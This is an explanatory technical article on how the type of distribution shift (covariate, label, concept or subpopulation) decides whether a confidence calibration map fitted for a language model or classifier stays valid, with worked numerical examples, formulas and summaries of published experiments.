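# How the type of distribution shift determines whether a confidence calibration map transfers

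## What does a calibration map learn, and what can change when the data change?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. Machine-learning models are often poorly calibrated, so developers correct their confidence after training. They compare the model's confidence with its results on outputs they can check, then fit a function, called a calibration map, that turns raw confidence into a probability. Developers usually fit the map in one setting and use it in another, where the questions, the users or the facts may differ. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and whether the map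 still gives correct probabilities depends on the type of shift.

For language models, the raw confidence is often a number that the model writes next to its answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test, but underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT. A map that lowers every score would improve calibration on the logic problems but worsen it on the trivia.

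### From 0.9 to 0.7

If a model states 0.9 confidence on a thousand answers and gets 700 right, a good calibration map turns 0.9 into 0.7. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar case with Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a test built so that common misconceptions point to wrong answers. The model stated 0.90 on a question about domestic-violence law. A map fitted on 200 other questions lowered this to 0.696, just below the 0.702 cut-off for answering without a human, so the question went to a person. The model's answer was wrong, but that one result is no evidence for the map, because 0.696 means that roughly seven in ten of all answers with a stated 0.90 should be right.

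The input X is everything the model receives and, for a language model, also the answer being judged. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), language models grade other models' answers, and X contains the prompt, the candidate answer and the reference answer. The score S is the raw confidence, between 0 and 1. Correctness Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The source is the setting where the developer has labels and fits the map, and the target is the setting where the map is used. The base rate P(Y=1) is the overall share of right answers in a setting.

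The reliability curve gives the true share of right answers at each score:

r(s) = P(Y=1 | S=s)

In the example, r(0.9) is 0.7. A calibration map g learns only an estimate of the curve r in the source. It holds one number for each score, so it doesn't record which inputs received that score or why the wrong answers were wrong.

Studies of calibration often report calibration error and the Brier score. Calibration error is the average distance between the stated probability and the true share of right answers at that probability, E|P(Y=1 | g(S)) − g(S)|. Researchers usually estimate it by sorting answers into confidence bins, often ten of equal width, and comparing mean confidence with accuracy in each, so the estimate depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score is the mean of (g(S) − Y)², and lower is better. It needs no bins, but it depends on both calibration and the ability to tell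 right answers from wrong ones. For example, a map that outputs 0.7 for every answer when 70% of answers are right has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21.

A Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so models can reach the same score in different ways. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen commercial models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 private four-option questions. Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 0.25 would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, though Gemini was right more often (82.7% against 76.0%) and Claude had the lower calibration error (0.069 against 0.086).

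### The standard maps

The most common maps work on log-odds, logit(s) = log(s/(1−s)), and return to probabilities through the inverse function σ. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number T:

g(s) = σ(logit(s)/T)

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. A T of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. It also turns 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.6 into 0.54, whether or not those values match the observed frequencies at those scores.

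Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another:

g(s) = σ(a·logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. The b term matters because temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move other scores across it. Shen proves that no temperature can calibrate a model if all its scores are above 0.5 and it is right less than half the time. Gemma3-1B, a model with a billion parameters, answered 25.5% of the grade-school science questions in the ARC-Challenge test correctly while stating high confidence. Its calibration error was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 with the best temperature and 0.030 with Platt scaling.

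Binning divides the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the fraction of correct answers in its interval. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function from score to correctness that best fits the data.

All of these are fitted to the source data, and the result can depend heavily on which data are used. Shen fitted temperatures for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 87.9% and the best T was 0.97. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was 69.2% and the best T was 8.94. A stated confidence of 0.9 becomes about 0.91 under the ARC temperature and about 0.56 under the TruthfulQA one. (Each temperature is fitted to all the stated scores together, so 0.56 need not equal the accuracy of answers stated at 0.9.) Median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, so lower stated scores can hardly explain a fall of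 almost 19 points in accuracy, and the reliability curve must have dropped. We can't determine from the two temperatures what in the data caused the drop.

### Four kinds of shift

A setting is a joint distribution of inputs X and correctness Y, which can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y). In each of the usual types of shift, one factor in a pair can change while the other stays fixed.

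Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a company fits a calibration map for its support assistant on questions from the general public, then opens the assistant to engineers who write in jargon. The assistant is as likely as before to answer any particular question correctly, but jargon-heavy questions come up more often. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists unfamiliar vocabulary and style as forms of covariate shift for language models.

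Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a language model judges code patches after a hidden test run has discarded a random half of the failing ones. If the team switches the test run off, failing patches become twice as common relative to working ones, but the distribution of patches within each group stays the same.

Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different chance of a correct answer. "Paris Saint-Germain" was the right answer to a question about Lionel Messi's club in 2022 and is wrong now. The question, answer and confidence score can stay the same while Y changes from 1 (correct) to 0 (incorrect). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same question to explain how developers edit outdated facts in a model. Changes in language can also cause concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the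 example of a word that used to signal a bad review becoming slang for something good.

In subpopulation shift, the source and target contain the same groups in different proportions. For example, a homework assistant might get half its questions in English and half in Portuguese during the trial, then nine in ten in Portuguese after launch. *Mind the GAP* (2024) represents the target as a reweighted sum of the group distributions, with weights unknown at training time.

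This last definition speaks of groups, where the other three speak of factors of the joint distribution, so subpopulation shift can coincide with any of them. It depends on what the groups are:

- If the input reveals the group, as the language of a question does, and each input keeps its chance of a right answer, then new proportions are a covariate shift.
- If the groups are the right answers and the wrong answers, new proportions are a label shift.
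- If the input hides the group, new proportions can be a concept shift. "21" is the right answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" for a user in the United States and wrong for one in Germany. When the prompt does not give the country and the user base moves from America to Germany, the same question and answer have a lower chance of being right.

*Change is Hard* (2023) uses the term "subpopulation shift" just as broadly. Its basic types include imbalance between classes and imbalance between attributes such as gender. It also includes attributes that are missing from the training data, which the definition used here excludes because it requires the groups to stay the same.

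Covariate and label shift can also coincide. If X determines whether the answer is right, as when it contains a complete sum and its result, P(Y|X) is always 0 or 1. A queue with more wrong sums of the same kinds then satisfies both definitions. Real changes may not fit a single type of shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together and a remedy designed for only one of them is inadequate.

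### When the map stays valid

Suppose the developer has done a perfect job in the source, so that g(s) equals the source reliability curve. In the target, the map still outputs r_source(s) for an answer with score s, while the true share of right answers at that score is r_target(s). The map therefore stays valid exactly when

P_target(Y=1 | S=s) = P_source(Y=1 | S=s)

at every score s that the target produces. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, call this the assumption of a stable calibration curve.

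The curve only has to hold at scores that occur in the target. How often each score occurs can change. For example, the model may output 0.9 twice as often in the target as in the source, and this alone does not stop the map from transferring. If the target contains scores that never occurred in the source, the developer has no data on the curve there and the map extrapolates. Binning and isotonic regression are an exception because they give several scores the same output, so errors at those scores can cancel. For these maps, only the average over the merged scores has to hold.

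Whether a calibration map transfers also depends on a condition on the score S, while the types of shift are defined in terms of the input X. Many different inputs can share a score of 0.9, and Wu and Resnick point out that a change in their mix can move the reliability curve even when P(Y|X) stays the same for every input. Knowing the type of shift alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the map will transfer.

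A calibration map can fail on new data even when the base rate stays the same. Afrin and Shihab construct a case with two equally common scores, 1/4 and 3/4. The scores are perfectly calibrated in the source, so the best map leaves them unchanged. One target is identical to the source. In the other, answers with score 1/4 are right three quarters of the time and answers with score 3/4 are right one quarter of the time. Accuracy is 50% and the scores have the same distribution in the source and both targets, so comparing accuracy and average confidence would reveal no difference. But the calibration error is 0 in the identical target and 1/2 in the reversed one.

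### Class label or correctness

Much of the theory comes from classification, where Y is the class of the input, such as sick or healthy, or one of options A to D. For example, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Classification under Label Shift*, change the shares of two classes from equal to 20% and 80% and plot how the uncorrected probabilities differ from the true ones. Work on language models more often takes Y to be whether the answer is correct. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) makes a related distinction between class-wise calibration, which requires a correct probability for every class, and top-label calibration, which considers only the class the model picked and so treats Y as correctness.

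Whether Y denotes the class label or correctness can change how a shift is classified. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 90% of those whose true answer is yes (yes-questions) and 50% of those whose true answer is no (no-questions). The two kinds are equally common in the source, so the model is right 70% of the time. In the target, 80% are yes-questions, but the distribution of questions within each kind is unchanged. This is a textbook label shift if Y is the class label, but not if Y is correctness. In the latter case, the base rate rises from 70% to 82%, but P(X|Y) also changes, because yes-questions make up 64% of correctly answered questions in the source and 88% in the target. A correction that assumes label shift is therefore no longer justified. The change is still a subpopulation shift, with yes-questions and no-questions as the groups.

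People who agree on what the terms mean can still classify the same shift differently. Moreo discusses a method by Chen and Su for classifiers trained on roughly balanced classes and then used where a few classes dominate. Chen and Su call this change covariate shift, but Moreo considers it closer to label shift because only the class proportions have changed. They disagree about which conditional distribution stays fixed, and each side's corrections depend on the answer.

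From here on, Y means correctness unless stated otherwise.

### Good ranking is no evidence of calibration

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting one half. It measures ranking, so a strictly increasing map cannot change it. If g is strictly increasing, and a right answer has score s₁ and a wrong one s₀, then g(s₁) > g(s₀) exactly when s₁ > s₀, and g(s₁) = g(s₀) exactly when s₁ = s₀. Every pair keeps its order, so the map leaves AUROC unchanged on the source data and on any target data. This applies to temperature scaling, and to Platt scaling whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from about 20 to about 5.

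A correct map and a badly wrong one can therefore have the same AUROC in the target. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.5. Right answers get 0.9 with probability 0.7, and wrong answers get it with probability 0.3. With a base rate of 50%, the source curve is 0.7 at the high score and 0.3 at the low one, and the map learns those values. Now suppose the base rate falls to 20% by pure label shift. Among 1,000 answers, 140 right ones and 240 wrong ones get the high score, so 37% of the high-scoring answers are right, while the map predicts 70%. At the low score, 10% are right, while the map predicts 30%. The calibration error rises from zero to 0.25, but AUROC stays at 0.70, consistent with the general result in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) that label shift leaves AUROC unchanged.

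A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Shen's tests on ARC-Challenge, Gemma3-12B had a calibration error of only 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than chance.

Accuracy is not a safe stand-in for calibration either. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration degrades under dataset shift even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that maps fitted after training improved calibration under mild image corruptions but lost their effect as the corruptions grew. Under severe shift, some models were worse calibrated with a map than without one.

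## Does a calibration map stay valid when only the inputs change?

Under covariate shift, a calibration map fitted on the source can fail in the target even though every input keeps its chance of a right answer. The map usually gives the right probability only on average over the inputs that share a score, and that average depends on the mix of inputs. The belief that calibration survives this kind of shift is common in medical statistics. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that a model predicting future illness from a patient's present condition stays calibrated when the mix of patients changes. That is true if the model gives every individual input the right probability.

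### The inputs behind a score

Let r(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x) be the chance of a right answer on input x. The score depends only on the input, so the reliability curve at a score s is the average of r(X) over the inputs that receive that score:

r_source(s) = E_source[r(X) | S=s]

r_target(s) = E_target[r(X) | S=s]

Both lines average the same function r(x), but over different mixes of inputs.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to some short questions and some long ones, and is right on 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. In the source data, short questions outnumber long ones three to one at this score, so accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a good calibration map leaves the score unchanged. In the target data, long questions outnumber short ones three to one at this score, so accuracy is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. No question has become harder, but the map now overstates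 accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The general formula uses the importance weight w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x), which is how many times more common an input is in the target than in the source. It requires overlap, meaning that every input found in the target could also have occurred in the source. To get the target's mix of inputs at a score, multiply the source's mix by the weights and divide by the average weight, so that the probabilities still add up to one:

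P_target(x | S=s) = w(x) · P_source(x | S=s) / E[w | S=s]

From here on, E and Cov refer to the source. Averaging r(x) over the new mix gives

r_target(s) = E[w·r | S=s] / E[w | S=s]

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

r_target(s) = r_source(s) + Cov(w, r | S=s) / E[w | S=s]

At a given score, the curve falls if the model is wrong more often on the inputs that become more common than on other inputs with that score, and rises if the model is wrong less often on them.

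In the example, suppose the score 0.8 is equally common in both settings. Short questions then have a weight of 1/3 and long ones a weight of 3. The average weight is 1 and the covariance is −0.2, which is the fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the score becomes twice as common in the target, both weights double, and so do the covariance and the average weight. Their ratio is unchanged, so the curve still falls by 0.2.

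The formula also limits the damage. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the curve can move at score s by at most

sd(r) · sd(w) / E[w]

with all three taken at that score. For the short and long questions this is 0.173 × 1.155 / 1 = 0.2, so the example reaches the limit.

### When the map transfers

If the map equals the source curve, it stays valid at a given score exactly when the covariance at that score is zero. This happens when the score determines r(x). For example, if all inputs with a score of 0.8 have the same chance of a right answer, changing the mix of those inputs doesn't change the accuracy at that score.

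The covariance is also zero when the weight depends on the input only through the score. Suppose a company fits a map on all of its assistant's answers and then applies it only to answers that score below 0.6, which go to a human reviewer. Every answer with a score of 0.55 goes to the reviewer, whatever its length or topic. The mix of inputs at 0.55 therefore stays the same, so the curve doesn't change there.

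A change in the mix of questions at a given score can also happen to leave their average accuracy the same. If a third of the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer, a third 70% and a third 50%, the average is 70%, and it is still 70% in a target that contains only the middle group.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the curve stays in place if and only if the average of r(X) at each score is the same in both settings. They call this condition expectation consistency. In their example, the input is a single number X that follows a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target. The score is 1 − 0.25X² and the true probability r(X) is 1 − 0.5|X|. Inputs at −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75 and have a true probability of 0.5. The source has more inputs at −1 and the target has more at 1, but the curve at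 0.75 is 0.5 in both, so a map that corrects 0.75 to 0.5 transfers. If the true probability were higher at 1 than at −1, the same shift would raise the curve.

A calibration map stays valid under every covariate shift with overlap only if the score fully captures r(x). If two groups of inputs share a score but differ in r(x), some target distribution will contain a larger share of one group than the source does, and the calibration curve will change.

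### Calibration on average and calibration at each input

A map g is calibrated on average at each score if g(s) = E[r(X) | S=s]. It is calibrated at each input if g(S(x)) = r(x) for every x, which is a much stronger requirement. Fitting a map to scores and outcomes is meant to achieve only calibration on average.

Calibration at each score is easy to confuse with calibration at each input. Van Amsterdam formally defines perfect calibration at each score, but the theorem on stable calibration assumes that the model's error is zero at each input. If the error is zero at every input in the source, and the target contains no other inputs, then the error is also zero in the target. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that average calibration generally changes if the model's miscalibration depends on the input. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover a typical calibration map.

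The paper's evidence cannot answer the question either. Its simulated prognosis example has one input variable, and risk rises steadily with it. A model that follows this rise gives each input a different score, so no score has a mix of inputs that could change. The paper also compares 1,170 later tests of 342 published models for cardiovascular disease, but the data contain AUROC values and no measure of calibration.

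A medical example in *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows how far the two kinds of calibration can differ. A model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, and 60% of them have cancer. But the group might be an equal mix of two types of patients, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. At a clinic with three patients of the second type for every one of the first, only 40% of those with a score of 0.6 would have cancer.

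Perez-Lebel and colleagues study the grouping loss, which for the Brier score is the variance of r(X) among inputs with the same score, averaged over all scores. The sd(r) in the limit above measures the same spread, so a small grouping loss means that moderate changes in the mix can do little harm at most scores.

Nobody can observe r(x) for a single input, but a developer can detect some of its variation with source labels alone. The developer splits answers with the same score by some feature of the input and compares accuracy between the parts. If answers with a score of 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one part and 80% in the other, a change in the proportions of the two parts will move the calibration curve. This comparison gives a lower bound on the variation, because it misses differences within each part. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the grouping loss that this variation causes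 in pre-trained image and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem in language models that generate text. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to the share of correct answers, but calibration was worse for questions about less popular people. It was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. An overall calibration curve from this test would therefore be a poor guide for an application whose users ask mostly about people from India or China.

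A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of American states and overconfident about academic citations. It proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups.

### A map too simple for the curve

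A map can also fail when the reliability curve has not changed. If temperature or Platt scaling cannot represent the true curve, the fit is a compromise weighted towards the scores with the most source data.

Suppose a model gives only the confidence scores 0.7 and 0.95 and is right 70% of the time at both. Almost all source answers score 0.95, so the best temperature is about 3.5, which turns 0.95 into 0.70. It also turns 0.7 into 0.56, but this hardly matters in the source, where that score is rare. If most target answers score 0.7, then for most of them the map understates the chance of being right by 14 points, even though the model is still right 70% of the time at both scores.

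Binning has a similar weakness because it assigns one output to every score in an interval. If the curve rises within the interval and the target's scores lie mostly at the lower end, that output is too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that merging scores in this way can only increase the grouping loss.

Afrin and Shihab built an extreme case using scores from language models that grade answers. They drew new outcomes so that answers with scores below the median were right 75% of the time and those above it 25% of the time. They allowed only Platt maps that never decrease, so no map could follow the falling curve. High scores were common in the source and low scores in the target. The map fitted to the source had an average Brier score of 0.324 on the target. Weighting the source data to resemble the target reduced this to 0.256. A map that gave 0.5 to every answer would have scored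 0.25, and the true curve would have scored 0.1875. Weighting thus removed the damage from the shift, but not the error caused by allowing only maps that never decrease.

A more flexible map can fix a poor fit without target data if the source has enough labels at the scores that matter. But it cannot correct for the difference between short and long questions, because any function of the score gives the same output for both when they score 0.8.

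### Weighting the source data

Importance weighting can correct for both problems. It rests on an identity for the expected loss in the target, where the loss ℓ can be the squared error or any other measure of how far a probability is from the outcome. For inputs that can be listed one by one, the proof takes three lines:

E_target[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σₓ P_target(x) Σ_y P(y|x) ℓ(g(S(x)), y)

= Σₓ P_source(x) w(x) Σ_y P(y|x) ℓ(g(S(x)), y)

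= E_source[w(X) ℓ(g(S), Y)]

The second line replaces P_target(x) with w(x)·P_source(x). For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals. Only the left side requires target labels. Minimizing the weighted loss on the source therefore gives the best map for the target that the chosen method can produce.

In the example of short and long questions, suppose 1,000 source answers have a score of 0.8. The model gets 675 of the 750 short questions and 125 of the 250 long ones right. With a weight of 1/3 for short questions and 3 for long ones, the right answers count as 225 + 375 = 600 out of 250 + 750 = 1,000. This gives 0.6, the correct value for the target. The new map is still calibrated only on average, because it gives 0.6 to short questions that the model gets right 90% of the time. If the mix changed again, the map would need new weights.

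The identity requires P(Y|X) to be the same in both settings, because the proof uses one P(y|x) for both. The score must also be a fixed function of the input. If the model produces its scores with randomness, Afrin and Shihab treat the random seed as part of the input.

The source must also overlap with the target, meaning it must include every kind of question the target does. If the source contained no long questions, its calibration curve would be 0.9 at a score of 0.8, but reweighting the source couldn't show how accurate the model is on long questions. If three quarters of the target's questions were long, the true share of right answers at this score could be anywhere from 0.225 to 0.975.

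Finally, the weights must be accurate, and developers normally have to estimate them. They commonly train a classifier on unlabelled inputs from both settings to predict which setting an input came from. If the training data has equal numbers from each setting, and c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)). If a quarter of the short questions in the pooled data come from the target, c(x) for a short question is 0.25 and the weight is 1/3, as in the example.

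The classifier needs the relevant features as input. If it receives only the topic of each question, and topic is unrelated to length, it will give short and long questions the same weight and the corrected map will still output 0.8. Estimating weights from the scores alone has the same effect. All inputs with the same score then get the same weight, so the covariance is zero and the estimated curve doesn't change. Such weights can improve the fit of a map that is too simple, but they can't correct for a change in the mix of inputs that share a score.

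### How much data is left after weighting

Weighting makes the fit depend heavily on a few examples when some weights are much larger than others. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each outcome has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of n outcomes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives n_eff. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a fuller derivation that treats the sum of the weights as random.

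The 1,000 answers in the example have an effective sample size of 429. Had the source contained 990 short questions and only 10 long ones, the weights for the same target would be about 0.25 and 75, and the 1,000 labels would be worth about 18. In large samples, the share of the data that remains is

n_eff / n = 1 / (1 + (sd(w)/E[w])²)

The ratio sd(w)/E[w] also appears in the limit on how far the curve can move, so the shifts that could move the curve most also leave the least data for correcting it.

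*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces effective sample size to a 1992 report by Kong and notes that researchers have sometimes misused it. A high value does not prove that the source and target data overlap, because it is calculated only from the weights, which may be wrong. Developers often cap large weights to keep the fit stable, which raises the effective sample size. In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real tasks, the capped weights had a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, even though a classifier could separate source from target texts almost perfectly.

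### Early tests on images

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, were among the first to show that a calibration map can fail when only the inputs change. They drew source and target points from two Gaussian distributions with different spreads. The true probability of the positive class depended only on a point's horizontal position and was the same in both settings. They trained a small neural network on the source and corrected its scores with isotonic regression. Of the points with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive in the source, but nearly all were positive in the target. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so the changed mix of inputs is a likelier explanation than an overly simple map. Weighting the source points by their true importance weights gave a result close to that of a map fitted with target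 labels.

Pampari and Ermon's next experiment is weaker evidence about covariate shift. They changed the proportions of two classes of photographs, then weighted each image according to its class. They call this covariate shift, but it is more naturally label shift, with Y as the class. When the proportions changed from 1:4 to 4:1, for example, weighting reduced the average calibration error with Platt scaling from 0.163 to 0.040, while using target labels gave 0.037. The weights were also exact, because they had set the proportions. When they added random noise to the weights, the weighted map could be worse than no correction.

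Results with estimated weights were mixed. With MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, both sets of handwritten digits, weighting reduced the calibration error of Platt scaling from 0.258 to 0.077. Fitting with target labels reduced it to 0.023. With Amazon product images as the source and photographs of office objects taken with a good camera as the target, weighting raised the error from 0.082 to 0.125. The uncorrected scores had an error of 0.038.

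In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) proved an upper limit on the squared calibration error in the target when no true weight exceeds a number U. The limit has two parts. One is the squared error on the source, with each example weighted by its estimated importance weight plus one half. The other is (1+U)⁴ times the amount by which the squared error of the source-or-target classifier exceeds the lowest possible. If the largest weight is 3, as it is for the long questions, the multiplier is 256, so an excess of only 0.004 raises the limit above 1 and makes it useless as a guarantee.

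Park and colleagues used the limit to guide training. Weighting alone reduced the calibration error of temperature scaling from 36.9% to 7.7% with USPS as the source and MNIST as the target, but raised it from 12.2% to 15.9% in the other direction. Their results were more consistent when they also trained the network to represent source and target images in similar ways, which makes very large weights less likely.

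### Changing the scores instead of weighting the data

Dong and colleagues avoid importance weights altogether. They retrain the classifier so that source and target inputs with the same score have the same average chance of a right answer. In the version that treats Y as correctness, they add a second output to the network and train it on source labels to estimate r(x), the chance that the predicted class is right. They then sort source and target inputs into bins by confidence and compare the average estimate in each bin. The expectation consistency loss is

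L = Σⱼ qⱼ · |mean estimate of r in source bin j − mean estimate of r in target bin j|

where qⱼ is the share of target inputs in bin j. Training minimizes this together with the usual classification loss. It requires target inputs but no target labels.

Apart from the binning, the loss estimates the average size of the covariance term in the formula above. If every question had a score of 0.8, the short and long questions would contribute |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2. Training could reduce this by giving short and long questions different scores, which no calibration map can do. A developer therefore needs access to the network's parameters and cannot add the method to a finished model as a map. The method also needs good calibration in the source, because it is designed only to make the curve the same in both settings.

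Dong and colleagues compared it with eight other approaches on image classifiers. These are some of the calibration errors in the target, in per cent:

| Source and target | Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | Expectation consistency loss | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
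| Photos, paintings and sketches to cartoons | DenseNet121 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet photos to sketches | ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Temperature scaling with source labels made almost no difference in these tests. The new loss did much better than importance weighting, but often only slightly better than the best competing method. It changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On the ImageNet sketches, a method that blends target images to create artificial labelled examples had an error of 15.7%.

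The remaining gap to the last column is large in two of the three rows, possibly because of poor overlap. A photograph and a sketch of the same dog have the same correct label, so P(Y|X) can be the same when Y is the class, but a collection of photographs contains almost nothing like a sketch. The method avoids the division by tiny source probabilities that makes importance weights very large. But it still relies on an estimate of r(x) for sketches from a network trained with labels only for photographs, and that estimate can't be checked directly without target labels.

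## Can a map be corrected when only the base rate changes?

Under label shift, a calibration map that was correct on the source data becomes wrong at nearly every score, but a single number is enough to correct it. That number depends only on the old and new base rates, and developers can estimate the new base rate without labels from the target data. The correction assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed, and it can make calibration worse when a change of task breaks that assumption.

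### One constant for the whole curve

Let π be the base rate in a setting. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

r(s) / (1 − r(s)) = [π / (1 − π)] · [P(S=s | Y=1) / P(S=s | Y=0)]

The last factor compares how often right and wrong answers get the score s. Under label shift, P(X|Y) is unchanged, and the score depends only on X, so this factor is the same in the source and the target. Dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it:

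odds_target(s) = k · odds_source(s), where k = [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)]

In log-odds, the whole reliability curve moves by one constant:

logit r_target(s) = logit r_source(s) + log k

Suppose the base rate falls from 50% to 20%. The overall odds of a right answer fall from 1 to 0.25, so k is 0.25. A source probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 1 when multiplied by k, so the new probability is 0.5. A source probability of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The largest fall is from two thirds to one third, while probabilities close to 0 or 1 change little. In the earlier example with two scores, the same constant turns the old map's 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.37 and 0.10, which match the shares of right answers in the target.

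Label shift requires only two weights, whereas covariate shift requires one for every input. Here, each right answer gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and k is their ratio. Inputs with the same score can differ widely in difficulty without affecting the result. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the same formula holds for bins, so it converts a bin's old share of right answers directly into its new share.

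### Why temperature scaling cannot make the correction

If the source scores were already calibrated, 0.5 should now become 0.2, but temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 unchanged. No single temperature works for the other scores either, since turning 0.3 into 0.10 requires a temperature of about 0.38, while turning 0.8 into 0.5 requires an infinite one.

Platt scaling can make the correction through its added constant b. If the source map is σ(a·logit(s) + b), the target map is

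σ(a·logit(s) + b + log k)

In the example, log k is about −1.39. A developer can keep a temperature fitted on the source and add this constant to the scaled log odds, which makes the map a Platt map. The constant can also be added to the log odds of outputs from binning and isotonic regression, except where those outputs are exactly 0 or 1. For example, a bin whose source answers were all correct has an output of 1, so its log odds are infinite and adding a constant doesn't change them.

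### Changes in the classes

When Y is the class of the input, as in most research on label shift, each class y has its own weight w(y) = P_target(y) / P_source(y), and the corrected probability is

P_target(y | x) = w(y)·P_source(y | x) / Σⱼ w(j)·P_source(j | x)

A developer has to know whether the distribution of inputs has stayed the same within each class or within the right and wrong answers, because one correction can raise a confidence that the other lowers. In the earlier example, a model was right on 90% of yes-questions and 50% of no-questions, and the share of yes-questions rose from 50% to 80%. In the source, its "yes" answers were right 64% of the time and its "no" answers 83% of the time. With Y as the class, the correction multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4 and divides the odds of "no" by 4. This gives the correct probabilities, 0.88 for "yes" answers and 0.56 for "no" answers.

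A developer who instead treats the rise in accuracy from 70% to 82% as label shift in correctness multiplies all odds by 1.95. This gives 0.78 for "yes" answers and 0.91 for "no" answers. The figure for "no" answers is 35 points too high, even though the developer used the correct new accuracy.

### Estimating the new base rate from a threshold

The simplest way to estimate the new base rate is to count how many answers score above a threshold. Suppose that in the source, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers do. In the target, 40% of all answers do. Under label shift, the 80% and the 30% still hold, so

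0.4 = 0.8·π + 0.3·(1 − π)

π = (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2

This method doesn't need calibrated scores, because it uses the measured shares of right and wrong answers that pass the threshold, here 80% and 30%. The two shares only need to differ, and a larger difference makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 target answers, the 40% pass rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and dividing by the difference of 0.5 doubles that to 3 points. If 70% of wrong answers passed, the difference would be 0.1 and the standard error about 15 points.

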